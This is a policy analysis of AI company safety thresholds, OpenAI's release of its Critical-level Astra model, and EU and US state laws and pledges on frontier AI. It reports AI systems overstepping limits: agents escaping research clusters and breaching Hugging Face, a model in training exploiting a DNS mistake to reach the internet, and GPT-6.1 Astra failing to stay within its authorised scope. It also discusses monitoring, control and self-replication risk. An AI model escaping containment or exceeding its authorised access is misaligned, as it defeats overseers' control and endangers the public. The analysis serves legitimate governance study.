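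| When | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Main reason | Role of the cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | None |
| Two weeks, before 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Stronger security after the incident | Partial: OpenAI also cited the early evidence about Astra |
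| From 7 August | Astra work below the new security requirements | Possible Critical capability | Direct |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Time to set and meet higher safety requirements | Partial |
| 11 days, after 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | None clear |
| Autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet safety standards | None clear |

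The Hugging Face incident exposed a weakness in any system of thresholds. A company that assigns safeguards according to capability will assign too few if it underestimates that capability. OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so wasn't monitoring it, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this the awkward part of the announcement.

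OpenAI now monitors much more of its work, which uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). It later replayed the incident's recorded activity through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the point at which they breached Hugging Face.

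On 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the internet's address book, and got limited access to the live internet. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This went beyond OpenAI's framework, which only required it to review its safeguards when it had evidence that they weren't working as expected.

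OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to trace to any rule. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the decision as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI doesn't say there that GPT-6.1 had crossed a new threshold. It had released the original Astra, which was already Critical, so it apparently held back the newer model because of how that model behaved.

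### Outside assessors and governments

On 16 November, more than ten weeks after Astra's release began, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of these tasks, as described, includes reviewing whether Astra's protections against misuse were good enough for a Critical model.

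The assessors also have less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

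Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment. Both points seem right, since Apollo's reports could reveal a good deal but OpenAI will still control some of the evidence.

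Governments had a smaller role in the release decision. On 7 August OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra. These tests could inform the company's judgement, but the framework gives no agency the power to overrule it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that it had found the safeguards sufficient, and did not mention government approval.

OpenAI's home government, the United States, had more influence on what came later. OpenAI said that the November assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. In the accord, the company had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. California sued OpenAI that month, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

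The summit bodies seem to have played no part. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI presented the Preparedness Framework as progress on its Bletchley and Seoul commitments. It didn't mention either set of commitments in its main posts on Astra's threshold in August and September 2026. No summit was due until the following June, and the Seoul text did not assign any official to ask about a model between summits.

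### The unfinished revision

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, after the warning about Astra but before the release. It then released its first Critical model under the old version. No revised framework seems to have appeared by early December, although the company has changed several of its practices. (The document it updated in October was the Model Spec, which describes how models should behave and is separate from the framework.)

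The most significant change concerns training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those that aviation and nuclear companies prepare. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

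By 18 November, a model started in a sandbox without live internet access and had to pass a safety review before each new stage of development. These reviews could catch dangers that a capability threshold misses, because they cover how a model behaves and what it can access as well as what it can do. However, OpenAI said only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group must assess the safeguards for every deployment within its scope. The new wording may simply reflect the larger number of decisions, but a revised framework should specify which ones the group must see.

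OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that would also apply to other companies. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggest that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model exceeds an agreed level of capability. They complain that OpenAI's own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

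They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

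## Company thresholds in European and American state law

Some of what companies promised voluntarily in Seoul is now required by law. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most capable models. The EU, California and New York require companies to write safety frameworks but let them choose their own thresholds. The bigger differences are in who can check a threshold and what happens to a company that breaks it.

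| Law | Who sets the threshold | Who can check it | What may follow from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The company, which has to justify it to the regulator | The European Commission's AI Office, which sees the full framework and can test the model | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or a demand to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| California's SB 53 | The company | Anyone can read the framework, and the attorney general can investigate | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
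| New York's RAISE Act | The company | A state office and the attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

### How the EU defines acceptable risk

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

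Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies divide each systemic risk into tiers. They must base the tiers on what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. They describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when one of their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. They must also justify how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. In Seoul, companies had said only that they "should" give reasons for their thresholds.

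The Code makes four risks compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Cohere's framework contained no capability thresholds in METR's comparison, but Cohere has signed the Code and would need such thresholds for any model with systemic risk. The list may explain why OpenAI brought manipulation back in the framework it wrote for its legal obligations, a year after dropping persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

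Companies must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and attackers can get around safeguards. Suppose a company's tier for stronger safeguards begins when novices using a model complete a certain laboratory task 20% of the time. In a trial, they succeed 17% of the time. If the company's past trials have understated what its models could do by up to five percentage points, the true figure could be 22%, and the company should treat the model as having reached the tier. The Code sets no such numbers and requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so a company that overrates its own tests could choose a small one.

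### What a company must do when the risk is unacceptable

A company that signs the Code may develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. "Use" includes the company's own use, whereas the Seoul halt clause left it unclear whether such use was covered. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce them before it proceeds. It must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

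The Code's rule on proceeding is stricter than Anthropic's current policy because it has no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic, which signed the Code, could try to include competitors' behaviour in its criteria for acceptable risk, but it would have to justify those criteria to the AI Office.

The Code makes one allowance for what other developers have done. A company doesn't have to meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This seems sensible, since a thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

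The AI Office receives the full, unredacted framework within five business days of the company approving it, and later receives every update with a list of changes and the reasons for them. By the time a model goes on sale, the office should normally also have a report explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it used, and what would undermine its reasoning. When OpenAI released Astra, it published the share of dangerous cyber requests the model refused, but not the share it had required. A report under the Code should help the AI Office judge much better whether such a result is good enough.

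Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The public may therefore be unable to tell whether a company has crossed one of its tiers, even when the regulator can.

### Which Seoul signatories signed the Code

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists eight of the twenty Seoul signatories as having signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the part that deals with thresholds.

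Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI, as Euronews (2025) reported. It still has to comply with the Act itself. The other ten companies (01.AI, G42, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) are not on the list. They did not necessarily refuse, since some may not sell a model in Europe that the safety chapter would cover.

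IBM and Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework for severe risks, but neither had done so by December 2025. If either sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, the Code commits it to giving the AI Office a framework. Mistral faced no obvious penalty for missing the Paris deadline, but failing to comply with the Act could now lead to a large fine.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

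The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can request information, get access to a model for testing, and require a company to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. The AI Office says it prefers to hold technical discussions with companies first and use the powers only if those fail.

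The Commission's power over unreleased models is less clear. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face incident. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad interpretation will lead to legal disputes.

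The companies that signed the Code agreed to assess risks both before and after release, but the Commission may struggle to enforce the pre-release assessments. A company that had promised to stop development at a threshold could keep training a model above it, and the Commission might have no clear legal basis to intervene until the company sold the model or lost control of it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some accounts give 29 August, when the Commission publicly confirmed the requests. One set covered model security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than thirty companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI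 Act Investigatory Powers*. The first set matters for thresholds because a company needs good tests and monitoring to know when its model has reached one.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said investigations were possible but information requests always came first. No fine or recall under these rules seems to have followed by early December.

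### California's law and the problem of vague promises

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, implement and publish a framework for their frontier models, according to the Legislature's summary. The framework must cover how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The company must review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason, according to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation. As under the Seoul commitments, the company can change a threshold as long as it explains the change.

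The California bill's main addition to the Seoul commitments is a penalty for companies that break their own frameworks. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a company that fails to comply with its framework, doesn't publish a required document or makes a prohibited false statement faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine.

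This may do little against a vague framework. In an invented example, two companies test similar models on a harmless version of a weapons task, and in both trials 10% of novices succeed without the model and 30% with it. The first company has promised not to release any model that more than doubles novices' success rate. The second has written that it "may consider" delaying a model that gives novices "meaningful" help. If both release their models, the first has broken its promise, but the second may not have.

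The first company has clearly broken its framework, since the success rate tripled. To win a case against the second, the attorney general would have to prove that the help was meaningful, and even then the company could reply that it had considered a delay and decided against it. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, as many already do. The Code of Practice should prevent some of this vagueness by requiring measurable tiers, although a European company could still set a tier too high.

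The maximum fine is also small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. An earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, but legislators reduced it in late amendments, which the California Legislature lists in another analysis. Legislators also exempted risk assessments for a company's internal use of its models from the public disclosure rules. Companies instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

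A specific promise to publish something is easier to enforce. In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including ones on loss of control, and might therefore have broken SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The attorney general can mostly settle this by checking whether the documents exist. It would be much harder to show that a published assessment had underestimated the risk.

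The Hugging Face incident exposed a different gap. SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). One likely reason is another late amendment, which limited some categories of reportable safety incident to those that cause harm. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called the narrower coverage a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

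California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and then served a subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says he was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, based on OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models without adequate safeguards. These claims don't depend on whether a model crossed a threshold in the company's framework. California's most serious action yet against a frontier developer therefore seems to rest on general law, and no fine under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December.

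### Where New York and Illinois go further

How California applies its law could influence other governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian model. It is stricter about repeat violations, with fines of up to $3 million, and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reports would help officials respond to an incident, but they wouldn't make a vague threshold easier to enforce.

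Illinois' SB 315 addresses the problem of checking more directly by requiring annual third-party audits. Huxiu adds that the law explicitly covers model development, although its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. An auditor could compare a company's promises with its internal test results, which outsiders otherwise rarely see, and the findings could help the state prove a breach. An audit is less useful if a company promises very little in its framework. In the earlier example, an auditor would quickly catch the first company but might have to report that the second had followed its policy.

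### Did the Seoul commitments lead to these laws?

The AI Act itself can't have drawn on the Seoul commitments, because the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, two months before the summit. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This is very close to the Seoul definition of frontier AI, probably because both used wording that was already in use around the Bletchley summit.

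The Code of Practice is a better candidate, since it appeared more than a year after Seoul. It shares the Seoul commitments' basic structure of a framework, thresholds, safeguards and a rule for when to proceed. Companies must also describe whether and how governments influence their decisions, much as they promised in Seoul. The Act required the drafters to consider "international approaches", and the safety chapter cites these when listing the four compulsory risks, though it doesn't name the Seoul commitments there.

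Some of the same people were also involved. Yoshua Bengio, who had welcomed the Seoul pledge, chaired one of the groups that drafted the chapter. Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the 2024 paper on risk thresholds, was a vice-chair. The drafters also had the companies' own frameworks to work with. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched existing company practices to the Code's safety measures. Seoul probably contributed by getting more companies to write frameworks, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the summit, so the drafters would have had examples without it.

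California's interest also began before the Seoul summit. Wiener introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed, in February 2024. In SB 53's findings, legislators noted that developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. This is good evidence that voluntary frameworks influenced the law, but weaker evidence that the Seoul commitments did, because the finding refers to industry practice in general.

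The clearest official link between the summit commitments and legislation is in Britain. In its response to a consultation on the cyber security of AI, the UK government wrote that it would place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and that this legislation would "build on the voluntary commitments" from Bletchley and Seoul. Britain has not yet passed the legislation.

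## Arguments for and against company pledges as a home for red lines

The laws in Europe and the American states leave most thresholds to the companies and don't apply to developers that do no business there. Voluntary pledges are therefore still useful, but people disagree about whether they are a good place to set red lines.

### What a pledge can do that a law can't

Companies can write a limit much faster than governments can. The Seoul signatories had nine months to publish their frameworks, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules for the most capable models until August 2026. A global agreement would probably take longer still. In July 2026, Annalena Baerbock,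 then president of the UN General Assembly, said governments and companies don't have to wait for all 193 member states to agree before protecting children from AI (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

Companies also know their own models better than anyone else. But their engineers' expertise in what a model can do gives them no special authority on how much danger other people should accept from it. Companies can also drop pledges as quickly as they adopt them. Anthropic was able to drop its pause pledge in February 2026 without asking any government.

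A pledge can also cross borders that governments have trouble crossing. Zhipu signed the Seoul text, for instance, while China's government stayed out of the ministers' statement a day later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, count this among the advantages of voluntary measures, since companies can follow one approach across countries with very different laws. The American pledge they studied even outlived the Biden administration's executive order on AI. (Surviving is easier for a pledge that nobody enforces.)

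In China, though, the Seoul pledge has gone mostly unfulfilled, because none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends that Chinese regulators make such frameworks compulsory. They would fit into prevention and early warning, the first two stages of China's existing emergency procedure.

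Wang and colleagues also value the freedom that pledges give companies to try different approaches and to aim at something other than minimising their legal risk. If a legislator had copied Anthropic's first thresholds into a statute in 2023, the law would have fixed in place tests that later proved ambiguous. But when a company changes its thresholds, outsiders struggle to tell whether it has learned something or is backing away from its commitment. A company's claim to have learned something would be easier to believe if someone outside it had to agree that the evidence had changed.

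Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI hoped the Seoul pledge would help the public judge companies, and to some extent it has. The Midas Project could grade the signatories only because they had promised something in writing. But Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action at a company that has changed nothing. That illusion is much more likely when the promise is vague, because nobody can show that the company broke it.

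Finally, a pledge can prepare the way for a law, as Dan Hendrycks of xAI expected in 2024. He has been fairly right so far, since the EU and California now require safety frameworks and New York will do so from January 2027. The companies that made the 2023 American pledge intended to keep it until regulations on the same issues came into force, but by mid-2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. The pledge may have made such a law seem less urgent, though it is hard to know.

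### What critics say

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, objects to companies' power to set their own limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports his warning that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI. A defender of pledges could answer that companies can write thresholds without having the final decision on them, since Europe's Code of Practice requires companies to justify theirs to a regulator. This answers Türk's objection only where such a regulator exists, and the Seoul commitments didn't create one.

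Türk also wants independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Wang and colleagues explain that without it, a company can claim to take part and do nothing, or do half of what it promised in a way nobody can check. The more recent pledges involve outside assessors, although the companies choose them in at least some cases.

A summit host can also drop the subject, as the French and Indian hosts did with thresholds, or later return to it. On 9 November 2026 President Macron, whose summit had sidelined the company frameworks, convened governments and seven AI companies to agree the Paris Call for AI security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes promises on independent testing, incident reporting and legal responsibility. The agreement is encouraging, but it again depended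 on one leader's interest.

The hardest complaint to answer is that the public and most governments have no say in company pledges. In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures" (Geo News, *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future*, 2026). Parliaments can still pass laws, but a law in Barbados won't make a Californian company stop training a model, even if people in Barbados would share the consequences. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued in November that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power. Most countries would have to act with others to do that.

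### The competition problem

A pledge can also hurt the company that keeps it. Suppose companies A and B each have a model above their thresholds and must decide whether to hold it back or release it. The numbers are invented and are in billions of dollars.

If only one company releases, it earns 4 and its rival loses 2 of its existing business. If both release, they share the market and earn 2 each. Each release also causes each company an expected loss of 3 from accidents, lawsuits and lost public trust in AI.

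| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +1 |
| **A releases** | A: +1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

A does better by releasing whether B holds back (+1 rather than 0) or releases (−4 rather than −5). B faces the same choice, so both release and lose 4, although both would have been better off keeping their pledges. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

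The result depends heavily on how much damage a company expects to suffer from its own release. If it expected to lose more than 4, it would hold back whatever its rival did. The dilemma arises because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, or because companies underestimate it. Governments could change this through liability law, and the Paris Call promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm.

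Real companies also care about things other than money. Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks in November 2026, even though its rivals had not promised to do the same. The table is a decent guide to the pressure on a company, but we can't use it to predict what a particular company will do.

### Reciprocity, verification and penalties

Suppose each company promises to hold back only for as long as the other does. If A breaks the promise, it gains 1 now, but B stops holding back and A loses 4 in every later round. Let *p* be the chance, after each round, that another such decision follows. A's expected future loss is

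4*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

This is more than 1 whenever *p* is above 0.2, so reciprocity can work even if the companies think another round is fairly unlikely. It fails if a company thinks this round will settle everything, for instance because the first developer to automate AI research would stay ahead permanently.

Each company also has to know what the other is doing. If A can release or use its model secretly, it gains without B responding. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged gaps in what they know about their rivals.

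Verification does little by itself, however, because A would still gain by releasing in full view if nobody reacted. Either the rival or an authority that can impose a penalty has to respond.

If a company were sure to be fined for a breach, a fine of more than 1 would make holding back the better choice in both columns of the table. If the authorities catch only one breach in four, the fine has to be more than 4. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a European fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, or 1.5 in the table's units. That is enough if the company is sure to be caught, but not if the chance is one in four. The Commission's power to take a model off the market may matter more, because it removes part of the reason for releasing the model.

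The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted to use market access on a much larger scale. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes that access to global markets should depend on whether a country's rules meet global standards, as checked by an international audit. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Macron similarly suggested in November 2026 that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles to gain market access. Losing the European market would hurt an American developer far more than a fine, but governments would have to be willing to do without the developer's models.

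### How companies kept an earlier promise

The best evidence on whether companies keep this kind of promise comes from the 2023 White House commitments. Fifteen companies made eight promises to the Biden administration that year, on subjects such as red-teaming, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in July 2024. Ten of these sixteen companies have also signed the Seoul commitments.

Wang and colleagues turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They then looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

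The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, but all sixteen had reported what their models could do, which also helps them market those models.

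The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and audio. Half of the companies didn't make models that produce either, so they had little or nothing to do. The eight that did still averaged 84%.

A company that got a zero in this study may still have kept its word. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some of the low scorers mostly don't develop models, so a promise to guard unreleased weights didn't suit them well. The researchers were also sometimes generous. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some exploitation.

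The study also can't show that the pledge changed what companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the existing practices of the first seven fitted the promises better.

The findings still weaken the case for relying on a pledge to enforce a red line. After more than a year, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what would count as keeping each promise, match the promises to the kind of company making them, and require a public report, perhaps after six months. A numerical threshold would meet the first recommendation, but a promise to prevent "meaningful"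 help with weapons would not.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, all Seoul signatories, made another pledge at the White House on 29 September 2026, when they and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

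The accord makes an important improvement on the Seoul commitments because the companies agreed to outside assessments, but it does not name a common auditor or testing method. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an auditor would assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A company can therefore pass even if its controls are designed to do too little.

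| Pledge | Limit on models | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | External red-teaming, but nobody monitors whether companies keep the pledge |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company's own thresholds, with a halt clause | None required |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None reported | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | None reported, though developers promise ways to interrupt their models | Qualified independent experts, with non-sensitive results in a public repository |

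The French presidency's communiqué on the Paris Call included no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have joined all four pledges. They could ask the auditors they accepted in 2026 to check the thresholds they promised in 2024, which would combine the most useful parts of both commitments. Neither the accord nor the Paris Call seems to require this.

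### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to set the limits. Its main reason is that if only some countries have rules, companies can move to the others, so it proposes a treaty to harmonise them. Governments would license advanced models, require safety audits and punish violations, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance, none of which a company pledge offers.

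The organisers also argue that red lines are feasible because they are the least that states can agree on. Rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. As precedents, they point to the Cold War treaties on nuclear and biological weapons and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles.

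The organisers think companies have already begun to put red lines into practice, and they cite OpenAI's rule on halting development at its Critical level. They want governments to build on the company frameworks by harmonising and strengthening these definitions. When OpenAI later released Astra, it decided for itself that it had satisfied the rule, which shows why the definitions need strengthening.

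By July 2026 the campaign had more than 300 prominent supporters, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had joined as an organisation. The organisers had held six workshops, and they report that the same six areas of danger, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, came up in every one. This is a hopeful sign, but it is much easier to agree on the subjects than on where the limits should be, and the campaign itself doesn't endorse any specific red line.

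It had asked for an agreement by the end of 2026 and will almost certainly miss that date. The organisers hoped governments would endorse some initial red lines in New Delhi, then define a clear set at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. Governments endorsed none in New Delhi. The next Dialogue is in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

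The closest thing to progress was the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched on 21 September. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) names eighteen countries whose leaders or senior officials endorsed it. The endorsers want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would have had an obvious reason to convene states over Astra.

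Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Governments could meet that timeline and still finish almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline, and the framework need not contain any red lines.

### Which red lines suit a company pledge

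A limit suits a company pledge if one company's restraint does some good by itself and someone can test for the danger before launch. It also helps if the company gives up little by keeping to the limit, because that reduces the temptation to release shown in the payoff table.

Company pledges suit a red line on help with biological weapons fairly well. Companies already run rough tests for this capability before release. As long as only one or two of them have a sufficiently capable model, their decisions largely determine whether a novice can get such help from AI. Refusing to give it also loses them few honest customers, though it can inconvenience biologists.

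Uncontrolled self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers without permission, fits badly. It could happen during training, before anyone has made a decision about release, and one careless developer could be enough to cause it. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance per year of letting a model escape in this way. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one escape is

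1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The figure falls only to about 17% if one developer eliminates its risk, but to about 10% if all ten halve theirs.

Fully automated AI research is the red line least suited to company pledges. A company could do it in-house without launching anything, and would gain an enormous advantage over its rivals. It might also expect no later round in this race, so reciprocity may fail. Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay concern models that could greatly speed up AI research, and both are conditional on its competitors.

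| Red line | Does one company's restraint help by itself? | Can anyone test for it before launch? | Better home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step help with a biological weapon | Yes, while few companies have a capable model | Roughly | Company threshold that a regulator reviews |
| Autonomous cyberattacks | For a while | The model's skill, yes; the harm also depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws | Company threshold at first, then shared rules |
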